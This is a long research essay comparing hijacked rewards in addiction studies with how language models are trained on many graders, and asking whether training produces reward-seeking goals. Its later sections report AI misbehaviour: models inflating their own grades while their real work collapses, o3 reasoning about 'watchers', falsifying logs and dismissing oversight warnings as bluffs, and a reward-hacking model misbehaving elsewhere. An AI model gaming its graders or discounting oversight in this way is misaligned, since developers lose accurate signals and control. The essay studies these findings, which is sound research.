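Pain can also hold back a hijacked reward. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Vincent Pascoli and colleagues in Geneva reported that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to produce compulsive behaviour in mice. In a larger study three years later, they let mice stimulate these neurons with a laser, then added a weak electric shock. According to the University of Geneva's *Drugs of abuse* (2018), 40% of the mice quickly stopped stimulating the neurons, while 60% carried on.

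The researchers could not say why the mice, which were genetically identical, split into two groups. But the connection from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum was stronger in the mice that carried on. Strengthening this connection in a mouse that had stopped made the mouse compulsive, and reducing its activity in a compulsive mouse made the mouse stop. All the mice received the same stimulation and shock, so the strength of the hijack alone can't explain which ones were captured.

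In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a different contribution, from the competing need to avoid the shock. Their mice also split into those that kept pressing for the laser despite the shock and those that stopped. Before any shocks, both groups had worked equally hard for the laser in a test where each stimulation required more presses than the last, so the mice that persisted did not seem to want it more. But when the shock came, neurons in their superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in defensive reactions, responded less than in the mice that stopped.

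Yang and colleagues then changed the activity of these neurons. Reducing it made mice that had given up self-stimulation behave more like the compulsive ones, and increasing it in compulsive mice reduced their self-stimulation. A hijacked reward can therefore take over behavior because whatever competes with it has weakened, even when the reward itself is no stronger.

When the reward comes with punishment, fewer mice persist with cocaine than with direct stimulation of their dopamine system. The University of Geneva's *How serotonin curbs cocaine addiction* describes mice that learned to give themselves cocaine and then began to receive a mildly unpleasant stimulus, such as a shock or a puff of air, with each dose. Only 20% continued. The other 80% may not show that the wish to avoid pain usually outweighs the reward, because cocaine raises serotonin as well as dopamine. In mice whose serotonin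 cocaine could no longer raise, 60% continued. Giving serotonin to mice that stimulated their dopamine system directly reduced the share that continued from 60% to 20%.

This result counts against explaining resistance to drugs entirely by competing drives. Both groups of animals faced the unpleasant stimulus, and presumably both still had all their other needs. The difference was a side effect of the drug, which seems to weaken the learning that leads to compulsion. Some of the restraint that people show with cocaine may therefore come from its chemistry, and a more selective hijack of the dopamine system might capture more people.

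These experiments couldn't show that any of the mice was wholly captured. The sessions in Yang and colleagues' study lasted an hour, the shock was mild, and the mice had food and water in their home cages. Their continued pressing shows that one competing need didn't stop the behaviour. A test of wholesale capture would need a long period in which the animal could eat, sleep and socialise, with stimulation always available. Valenstein and Beer's experiment comes closest to that, and the rats in it looked after themselves.

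### Payment, delay and people

Most people who try addictive drugs do not become addicted. The University of Geneva estimates that 20% of cocaine users and 30% of opiate users do. These figures can't show that other motives prevented addiction, because the people who stopped may have differed in many ways from those who didn't. Trials of contingency management are better evidence because they deliberately add a rival reward. Patients typically receive a voucher or a small prize each time a test shows they have not used a drug.

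In 2021, Bolívar and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of this research, covering more than 10,000 patients who were already taking medication for opioid addiction. By the end of treatment, payment had increased abstinence by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, a medium effect. The effect was somewhat larger for cocaine and other stimulants. The benefit shrinks when the payments end. A meta-analysis by Ginley and colleagues, also from 2021, found that at follow-ups of up to a year, the odds of abstinence were 22% higher after contingency management than after other treatments.

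A voucher can work when the prospect of losing a job or a marriage hasn't, even though the voucher is worth much less. The voucher comes soon and reliably, while the losses come late and depend little on any single dose. The rats gave up company when the door opened too slowly, which suggests that delay matters a great deal.

In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) defines a hijacked reward by its timing. He argues that addictive choices use the same reward process as ordinary ones, but the preference for them is temporary. One mechanism is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first stretch of waiting and more slowly after that. A simple version divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. For example, a drug might be worth 5 tonight, while staying sober brings something worth 10 three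 days later.

| | Drug | Staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a week before | 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.6 | 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.9 |
| Judged on the night | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |

A week ahead, the person prefers to stay sober, but on the night they prefer the drug. If each day of waiting cut a reward by the same percentage, the preference would never reverse. Ainslie adds that people underestimate appetites they don't feel yet, so a craving can raise the drug's value more than they had planned for. A voucher the next day for staying sober would make sobriety worth more on the night itself, when the person chooses.

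*What does a dollar mean to you?*, a 2025 article on contingency management, proposes combining payment with rewards that patients value for their own sake, such as social ones. As support, it cites the rat experiments and work in which social bonds made prairie voles choose amphetamine less often. The article presents its proposal as a hypothesis and cautions that which rewards can compete with drugs will vary between people, depending on what they value.

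People given brain stimulation have occasionally behaved like the rats in the one-hour experiment. In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. At the worst point she used the device all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, and she developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back, the kind of reversal Ainslie describes.

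This is one patient in chronic pain, so her case is weak evidence of how often this would happen. But she had the same innate drives as anyone else and could use the device around the clock, so continuous access doesn't guarantee the balance that Valenstein and Beer saw. Her other motives led her to ask for help but weren't strong enough to make her stop.

Most of the evidence therefore fits the premise that a hijacked reward has to outcompete other rewards, but having other drives does little to guarantee protection. Rats with the same set of drives starved under one schedule and stayed healthy under another. To hold back a hijacked reward, a rival reward must be available at the moment of choice, require little enough effort and arrive soon enough, and the animal must register it at full strength. Even then, some animals and people keep choosing the hijacked reward, and they may be the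 majority when the hijack acts on dopamine neurons alone.

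## Do trained AI systems really receive only one reward?

The rats that gave up heroin for company chose between two levers that were available at the same time. A language model in training also gets rewards from many sources, but most of them score different tasks, so the model never has to choose between those rewards in a single answer. When several sources score the same answer, the training system usually combines their scores into one number before the model learns from them.

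### From many graders to one number

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's first attempt to train a language model on all the company's environments at once. An environment is a set of tasks with a grader that scores the model's attempts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments, in areas including maths, code, safety, chat and puzzles.

The model makes several attempts at each task, 16 in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the training system then sends each attempt to the grader for the task's environment. If the task is a competitive programming problem, the grader compiles the program and runs it against a set of tests. The program gets 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. If a task has no such tests, the score can come from a reward model trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer.

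Long answers often need a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), another language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judges each criterion separately. The main criteria are weighted 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 by importance, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. An answer that met a 1.0 criterion and a 0.3 criterion but missed a 0.6 criterion would score 1.3 out of 1.9, or about 0.68. Other criteria describe mistakes, which lower the score, but not below zero.

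Other systems add up different kinds of score. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent with reward weights of 0.5 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format, 0.05 for length and up to 0.3 for how the agent uses its search tool. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports. It adds rewards for format, citations and searching to a rubric score, which has the largest weight.

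Some penalties are large enough to act as limits. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a research plan loses a full point if it runs over 750 words or lacks the required tags. Since the rubric score can't exceed 1, a perfect plan of 800 words scores 0. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives every unfinished attempt the same reward, −0.5. It also subtracts 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning, because a model could otherwise meet the safety criteria more easily by leaving its reasoning out.

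The scores for a single answer can therefore conflict. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that training on a rubric raised a model's score on a test of learning from documents from 22.8 to 24.6, but made its answers much longer. With a length penalty that began at 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) and cut the reward to zero at 16,000, the model wrote less but scored 20.91, lower than before the training.

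### What the merging loses

A total of 0.68 doesn't show which criteria the answer met. With a reward model, some of this information is lost even earlier. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) points out that someone may prefer an answer because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or just shorter. If the training data contain only the preference, the reward model has to learn from an average of these reasons.

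Zhou and colleagues accept that one number can work well when the objectives are measurable and stable, share a common scale and may legitimately be traded against each other. Passing a set of software tests nearly meets these conditions. But in a weighted sum, a high score for helpfulness can offset the penalty for breaching someone's privacy. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops a method that maximises one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. As with the limit on an animal's risk of death, a gain on one objective then can't make up for missing the threshold on another.

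More information disappears when the training system turns the total into a learning signal. Many of these projects use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the attempts at a task with each other. If the model makes $G$ attempts and attempt $j$ has a total reward of $r_j$, its signal is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

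where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. Training makes attempts with a positive signal more likely and attempts with a negative signal less likely.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this on a task with two criteria, each worth 1 point. Suppose the model makes two attempts, the first meeting neither criterion and the second meeting one. The totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the signals are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second attempt instead meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles. The signals are therefore still −0.71 and +0.71, and the model learns no more from meeting both criteria than from meeting one.

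Less information is lost when scores in the group vary. Three attempts with totals of 0, 1 and 2 get signals of −1, 0 and +1, so the best one stands out. But totals of 0, 1 and 1 still give the same signals as 0, 2 and 2.

Adding the rewards first also gives more influence to those that vary more, as *Decomposer* (2026) notes. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reward for correctness ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for format from 0 to 1. Correctness could therefore move the total six times as far as format, even though both had the same weight.

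### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, propose normalising each reward within the group before adding them. The sum then goes through a second normalisation across the whole training batch, so that the signal doesn't grow as designers add rewards. Without that last step, the two-criterion example looks like this:

| Totals of the two attempts | Signals if rewards are added first | Signals if rewards are normalised first |
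|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When one attempt meets both criteria and the other meets neither, the first now gets twice the signal. But the model still learns from one number per attempt, and that number doesn't always show which criterion the attempt met. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two attempts meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second. They write that their method gives these attempts non-zero signals. This is true for each criterion separately, but with equal weights the two sets of signals are exact opposites and cancel when added.

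Separate normalisation did better than GRPO in most of their experiments, though not by a large margin. They trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format. Over five runs, its average accuracy was 32.8% with separate normalisation and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% for GRPO. When they instead left out the division by the standard deviation, as some other researchers do, the model never learned the format.

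A second task rewarded models for answering maths problems correctly and for keeping answers to 4,000 tokens or fewer. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, a small DeepSeek model scored 29.4% after training with separate normalisation and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training, it scored 29.8%, but more than nine in ten of its answers were over the length limit. Separate normalisation therefore shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

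The paper describes its method as consistently better, but GRPO was slightly ahead in a few comparisons. For example, it scored 94.1% against 93.9% on another maths test with a larger model. When the researchers used three rewards to train a model to write code, the two methods had similar pass rates, though separate normalisation led to fewer bugs. Other projects have since adopted the paper's method, including *Decomposer*, which turns music into computer programs, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent.

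Neither method stopped the easier reward from dominating early in training. In the maths experiment, the small DeepSeek model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the length limit. This is probably because attempts at a hard problem often differ in length even when all of them are wrong, so length is then the only thing the model can learn from.

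Giving the length reward only to correct answers, much like the rule Verma used for his search model, worked better. With separate normalisation, the larger model's AIME score rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

In the five-channel model, a hijack of the food channel won whenever its reward was more than 5. Normalising each channel separately would change that. If a training system compared the hijack with an ordinary day, the hijack would get +0.71 for food and −0.71 for each of the other four channels, a total of about −2.1, so training would make it less likely. This would be true even if the hijack's reward were a million, because normalisation removes the size of the reward.

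This limits how much influence one channel can have, which a plain sum does not. But it depends on the hijack doing worse on the other channels, and on their graders still working. It also exaggerates trivial differences, since a food reward of 1.01 against 1 would count as much as a million against 1. Many of the graders described above have a maximum score anyway, so a hack is more likely to succeed because it is easy than because its reward is enormous.

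### Rewards from measurements of the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) go much further than a list of graders and propose that future agents learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world. They object that people usually judge an AI's answer before anyone knows its consequences, so the AI can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They write that the world offers many possible grounded rewards, including exam results, profits, energy use and reports of pain.

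They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a reward that was still a single scalar. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combined the signals. In a podcast, Silver applied this to the thought experiment about a machine that covers the world in paperclips. He suggested that a system that received people's distress signals would change its combination of rewards once the paperclips began to upset them.

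Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that every such combination can go wrong. A powerful agent rewarded for steps could take the user's fitness tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise without end. If the user's approval counted, the agent could extract approval by force. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting is dangerous, and he compares a choice among a hundred such signals to "a 100-dimensional snake pit". (He admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread how the adjustment would work.)

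A second signal would help with some of his examples more than others. The paint shaker fakes the step count but doesn't affect heart rate or sleep, so a rule that required all three to improve would reject it. Forced exercise could raise both heart rate and step count without faking anything. More measurements of fitness would not prevent this, because none of them measures whether the user consents.

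User feedback is supposed to supply that measurement, but this makes everything else depend on the feedback. Silver and Sutton themselves note that one could see human feedback as the single overall reward, which the grounded signals help to maximise. An agent that controlled the feedback could influence the weight on every other signal.

Byrnes's objection concerns agents that can outwit or overpower the people who train them. He accepts that the usual practice of watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward will keep working for a while, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists. But he thinks it would have to make kindness and following norms rewarding in themselves, as human social drives do, and that nobody yet knows how those drives work. On this view, the kind of reward matters more than the number of rewards.

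### How graders differ from drives

Even if an AI system had as many graders as a person has drives, they would compete less with a hijacked reward. Hunger and tiredness both affect a person's decision to stay at a party, but when a language model writes a program, the maths and chat graders don't score it. If the model finds a way to fake the coding tests, its reward in the other environments doesn't fall, at least until the habit spreads to them.

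The environments do have competing effects on what the model learns. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on a single environment made the model much worse on other benchmarks, whereas training on all of them together gave stable gains. A model that learned to treat every request as a coding problem would lose reward in the other environments, so training would push against this. This helps prevent one task from taking over all the model's behaviour, but it works by averaging over thousands of separate tasks and doesn't give the model the kind of competing reward at the moment of choice that held back the rats.

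Graders don't satiate either. Group normalisation has an effect a little like satiation, because a reward that every attempt earns gives no signal, so the model learns only from rewards that differ between attempts. But a full animal loses nothing by leaving food, whereas if one of the model's 16 attempts misses a reward that the other 15 earn, that attempt gets a strongly negative signal for that reward, so training keeps the model collecting it.

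Hunger also changes how much food is worth relative to everything else, whereas designers fix the weights on graders or change them according to the task. For example, the training of *Nemotron 3 Super* included a low-effort mode, applied to 2% of prompts at first and later to 1%. In this mode the reward depended on the number of tokens as well as on correctness, but the model had no internal need for brevity that grew when it wrote too much.

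Human drives start in different organs and nerve pathways, while graders often share hardware, software or even the same judge. NVIDIA runs its environments through one framework, NeMo Gym. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Mini scores every criterion, so an answer that gets an undeserved high score on one may get it on several. The grader in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and it may well miss the same errors as the model it grades. Sharing a computer also raises the risk that one break-in gives access to all the graders on it.

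Finally, a person feels hunger, pain and loneliness throughout life, while a language model usually receives no reward once its developer has released it. Any competition between its graders then affects it only through the habits it learned in training. But a released model that fakes a test also gets no reward for it and doesn't learn to do it more often. Silver and Sutton instead want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over many years. Such an agent could keep learning from a hijacked reward after its release, as an addict does, so it would still need other rewards that could compete with the hijacked one.

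The phrase "one scalar" therefore describes only the last step of most language-model training, where a single number determines how the learning algorithm treats each attempt. That number comes from sources such as tests, rubrics and human judgements. But these sources aren't much like a set of drives, because most of them never score the same action as each other.

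## Does training on one reward produce an agent with one goal?

An agent weighs reward capture against whatever else it wants at the time, and the number of goals it has can differ from the number of rewards it was trained on. Some researchers expect training on a single scalar reward to produce an agent with many goals, which would compete much as drives do. Others expect an agent trained with many graders to have only one goal, scoring well.

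### How one reward can leave many aims

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from what a reward does to a learner. When someone out for pizza with friends takes a bite, the taste triggers a reward in the brain. The brain then works out which earlier thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, or that it would be fun to see friends. Thoughts about reward don't become more likely unless the person was already having them.

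Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing just before, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers the button, Turner sees no reason why it would start acting for the sake of the button, since it has never done so before. It can also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and that the rubbish would then stay on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason.

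A single scalar reward can strengthen different aims in different situations. If the trainer also presses the button when the robot waters a dry plant, the robot may acquire one aim triggered by rubbish and another triggered by dry plants. When it sees both, the aims compete. If the robot spent all day pressing the button itself, it would neglect both aims.

These aims are less secure than hunger, which returns every day whatever the animal has learned. If the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would make it more likely to press again, and further presses could displace its other aims. Turner proposes keeping the button away until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. This protection depends on the robot developing its other aims before it gets access to the button.

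Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they rely on conditions that real learners don't meet, such as trying every action. Turner points out that if the theorems applied to people, their learning algorithms would lead them to travel across the world to take cocaine.

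Turner acknowledges limits to the argument. It covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, without a separate model of the world. He expects intelligent agents to have some weaker interest in reward, and he grants that some people value it strongly. In 2022 he had also not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model already trained on text about rewards and graders. He has since accepted that such a model can have thoughts about reward from the start, and that training can strengthen them.

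### What a planning agent wants

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that plan. The agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* predicts where each plan would lead and uses its value function to choose one. It can't use its reward function to evaluate imagined futures, so it relies on learned values, which it attaches to things it can think about, such as food or friendship. Byrnes pictures an agent with desires and a small demon that edits them whenever the actual reward differs from what they predicted. Together they maximise reward, but the agent alone pursues its desires.

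Once the agent knows it has a reward signal, the signal can become one of the things it desires. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind.

Two features of learning may keep the drive weak. Credit for an unexpected reward may go mainly to whatever came slightly before it, and the reward signal itself arrives too late for that. Credit also tends to stay with the first thing that predicted the reward. Suppose a child learns that sweets are worth 10. Years later she learns that sweets are rewarding because they cause certain signals in her brain. Those signals predict the same 10, but sweets already predict it, so there is no prediction error left to make the signals attractive. This is the blocking effect from the cocaine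 experiments, but with ideas instead of lights and tones.

The order could be reversed in a language model, which learns about tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. "The grader will like this" might then be the first idea to predict reward, and more specific aims would get less of the credit. For models trained with GRPO, this is only an analogy, because GRPO doesn't use a learned value function.

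Byrnes leaves open whether a robot with a reward button would want to seize it. If a wireheading drive appears, he expects the weak kind, which the agent would trade off against its other desires, leading to partial capture.

### One aim that fits every grader

The variety of graders in language-model training could instead favour a single goal, which is to score well. Making the tests pass earns reward in coding tasks but not in chat, whereas getting a high score from the grader earns reward in both. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, with 100 tasks of each kind. Training can strengthen an aim that fits only one kind of task at most 100 times, but it can strengthen the aim of scoring well 100,000 times. If the model trained only on Go, training could strengthen the aim of winning as often as the aim of scoring well.

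Turner allows for this possibility, but he notes that training selects equally hard for doing the rewarded activities themselves. Doing what the user asked is also a general aim that fits nearly every task, just as scoring well is. Training favours scoring well over following the request only where the two call for different behaviour, for example where a model can fool a test. On this view, the quality of the graders matters at least as much as their variety. A general wish to score well may also add little to a model's performance, since the model still has to work out what each task requires.

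In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more general account called the behavioural selection model. Mallen's later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains how it works. A "cognitive pattern" is something in the model's thinking that drives its choices. The account asks which patterns cause actions in training that help those same patterns to survive and influence the model after its release. Three kinds of motivation do especially well:

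- **Fitness-seeking.** The model wants a high score, or wants training to preserve its influence.
- **Scheming.** The model wants something else in the long run, such as power, and scores well in order to get it.
- **A kludge.** The model has a patchwork of narrower aims that together score well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering users.

All three can lead to the same behaviour in training, including reward hacking, so you can't tell from a model's scores which one it has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to expect one goal instead of a patchwork: training strengthens a widely useful pattern in more situations. A schemer also has a single goal, but it has to reason that scoring well is a means to that goal. If it never uses this extra step in training, it may lose the step and become a fitness-seeker. The post still calls it "far from certain"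 that fitness-seekers will arise.

According to the same post, a model that wanted its training reward would capture it if it found a bug that let it overwrite the reward. But a model with a patchwork of aims might routinely hard-code test answers without caring about the reward it gets for them. Mallen expects such a model to be poor at pursuing strategies unlike those it learned in training.

Evolution selected for reproductive success and left people with a patchwork of drives, including curiosity, sociability and a wish for status, in proportions that vary from person to person. But our ancestors had no concept of reproductive success that evolution could have turned into a goal, whereas a language model has a concept of a grader.

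Replying to criticism, Mallen accepts that the account leaves out reflection, meaning an AI's own thinking about what it wants, and that reflection might be the main cause of the AI's motives. He also expects AI motives to keep changing after release, as culture has changed human ones. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, Anders thinks reinforcement learning is most likely to produce models that want reward on the current task. Anders adds that models with longer-term aims could come from earlier training and survive if the selection against them is weak.

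### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting tested whether language models would exploit control over their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

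In the experiment's control condition, the reward was the answer's true score, which for summaries measured overlap with a reference text. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward, so it could earn the maximum by giving itself full marks for nonsense.

In the selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The models overrated themselves most on summaries, by about 0.92, compared with 0.20 on film reviews. Part of the gap on summaries was ordinary overconfidence, since the models still overrated themselves by about 0.55 when their grades didn't affect reward.

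Llama mostly abandoned its tasks in the selfgrade condition, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and faking as two sources of reward that add up. That explanation is strange because right answers earned nothing in this condition. Single-digit arithmetic is easy, so Mistral may simply have kept the ability because training didn't penalize right answers.

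The set-up resembles the hijack in the five-channel model that takes only a few seconds. Writing a high grade didn't stop either model from answering well, but once the faked grade was at its maximum, the quality of the answer no longer affected the reward used for training. The experiment shows local cheating in two small models. It doesn't show that either model had reward as a goal, since training can strengthen a model's habit of printing a high number without giving it that goal.

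Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also affect what a model does elsewhere. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to hack its rewards in coding tasks began to misbehave in unrelated situations. If that misbehaviour earned no reward, training seems more likely to have changed the model's general character than to have given it the goal of high scores.

### Models that think about their graders

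Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of this reasoning is about how they will be scored. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this "metagaming", a term that covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the task presents. The researchers studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before the model had any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming more broadly also increased in tests of engineering ability.

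Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also became more common in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. The model developed its own vocabulary for graders, including "watchers" and "scoreboard". In one test it wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval, and more metagaming didn't always lead to worse behaviour. In one test, the model could give a safety board false answers about its wish for power. It reasoned increasingly about what the test rewarded as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. The researchers also ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's 2025 study and found no misaligned behaviour. This needn't contradict Anthropic's result, because successful reward hacking remained very rare in this part of o3's training.

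Safety training reduced metagaming unevenly. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model had become honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers also confirmed metagaming in ordinary use, in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

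In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs about graders to test whether it acts on those beliefs. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses list comprehensions than the second. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards what graders reward.

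The contrast with the developer matters because the model has to choose between the graders' preference and the developer's. If it learned only that graders like list comprehensions, it might use them because it assumed everyone likes them, or because the articles had made them more familiar.

The grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late stages of o3's reinforcement learning. The corresponding gap for conflicts between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, changed less and stayed near zero. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack rewards. One had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model, which had learned to hack less strongly, changed far less. Learning to cheat can therefore accompany a broader sensitivity to graders, but they stress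 that neither implies the other. For example, a model may skip difficult tests out of learned habit, without reasoning about reward.

A model gives up nothing by changing its coding style, so these gaps show only that the grader's preferences matter when little else is at stake. Højmark and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise. One copy believed that graders reward finishing by any means, and the other believed that they reward honesty. This belief had little effect on the model's honesty early in training but a large effect late in training. The result is better evidence of general reward-seeking, because the belief affected something as important as honesty. But the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and a model can be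 sensitive to its grader and still have other aims.

Turner sets a stricter standard for a "reward optimizer", which must reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests something closer to this choice. A model receives a direct instruction to produce one output and a hint that a different output would earn a reward. The model followed the hint more often late in its reinforcement learning than earlier. It sometimes did so even after an explicit warning that humans would review its reasoning in such cases, and it often dismissed the warning as a bluff.

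In the comments on the post, a researcher involved in the work wrote that the right conclusion from the model's reasoning is "we can't tell what it is", although a common first reaction was that the model wanted reward on the current task. One reader argued that only a model close to wanting reward on the current task would cheat so openly, since a schemer would try to hide. The researcher disagreed, because the model had not yet had any safety training and so had little reason to expect open cheating to have bad consequences for it. The model also often persuaded itself that the developers wanted it to follow the hint.

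These results support the view that the model has a general interest in scores that sometimes overrides its instructions. They are not evidence of wholesale capture, because the model was choosing between two ways of answering and was never offered an endless supply of reward in place of its work. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests testing that choice with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. But a model that treats warnings as bluffs may not believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like fitness-seeking.

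### Could a wish for reward be satisfied?

If a model does want high scores, its developers might easily satisfy that wish. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, but food is cheap enough in many places that people rarely commit crimes out of hunger. Developers could similarly give a model a high score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work so that it kept trying. If the model cared only about receiving the score, they wouldn't have to use that score to update the model they release.

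Suppose a model values only its score, and the maximum score per task is 1. If honest work scores 0.3 on average, and cheating scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it is caught, cheating has the higher expected score whenever its chance of success is above 30%. If the model is sure of scoring 0.99 without cheating, that chance must be above 99%. If the model also had other aims, the wish for reward would then affect fewer of its choices, as hunger does after a meal, and the other aims would affect more.

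This works only if developers can fully satisfy the wish. The post lists some that would be hard to satisfy, including wishes for long-term power or for influence over the model that does a company's most important work. The model also has to believe that the developers will keep satisfying its wish.

Satisfying the wish for reward could also make matters worse by giving the model's other aims more influence over its behavior. If 90% of a model's motivation were a wish for reward and 10% a wish for power, satisfying the first would leave the wish for power to guide its behavior. The model would still have a reason to avoid getting caught seeking power, since it would then stop receiving reward.

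The post suggests finding out what a model wants by offering it real choices, such as one between a guaranteed payment and a chance at whatever it wants most. In the post's two trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It refused both options in one trial, and in the other it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for completing the task.

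## Do artificial agents with several rewards resist capture better?

The cleanest test would train two groups of agents that differed only in their number of rewards, then offer both the same hijack. Some of the experiments below offer a hijack but keep the number of rewards fixed, while others compare single-reward agents with multi-reward agents but offer no hijack. They still show what happens to the five-channel model's protections when an agent has to learn its behaviour by trial and error.

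### A button that relieves every need

The agents in the five-channel model always chose the option with the highest total reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer gave learning agents a hijack that such an ideal agent would barely use, but nearly all the learning agents failed at their task.

In Metoyer's first task, DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. It sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. The reward for reaching the goal is almost 1 if the agent is quick and about 0.1 if it arrives just before the step limit.

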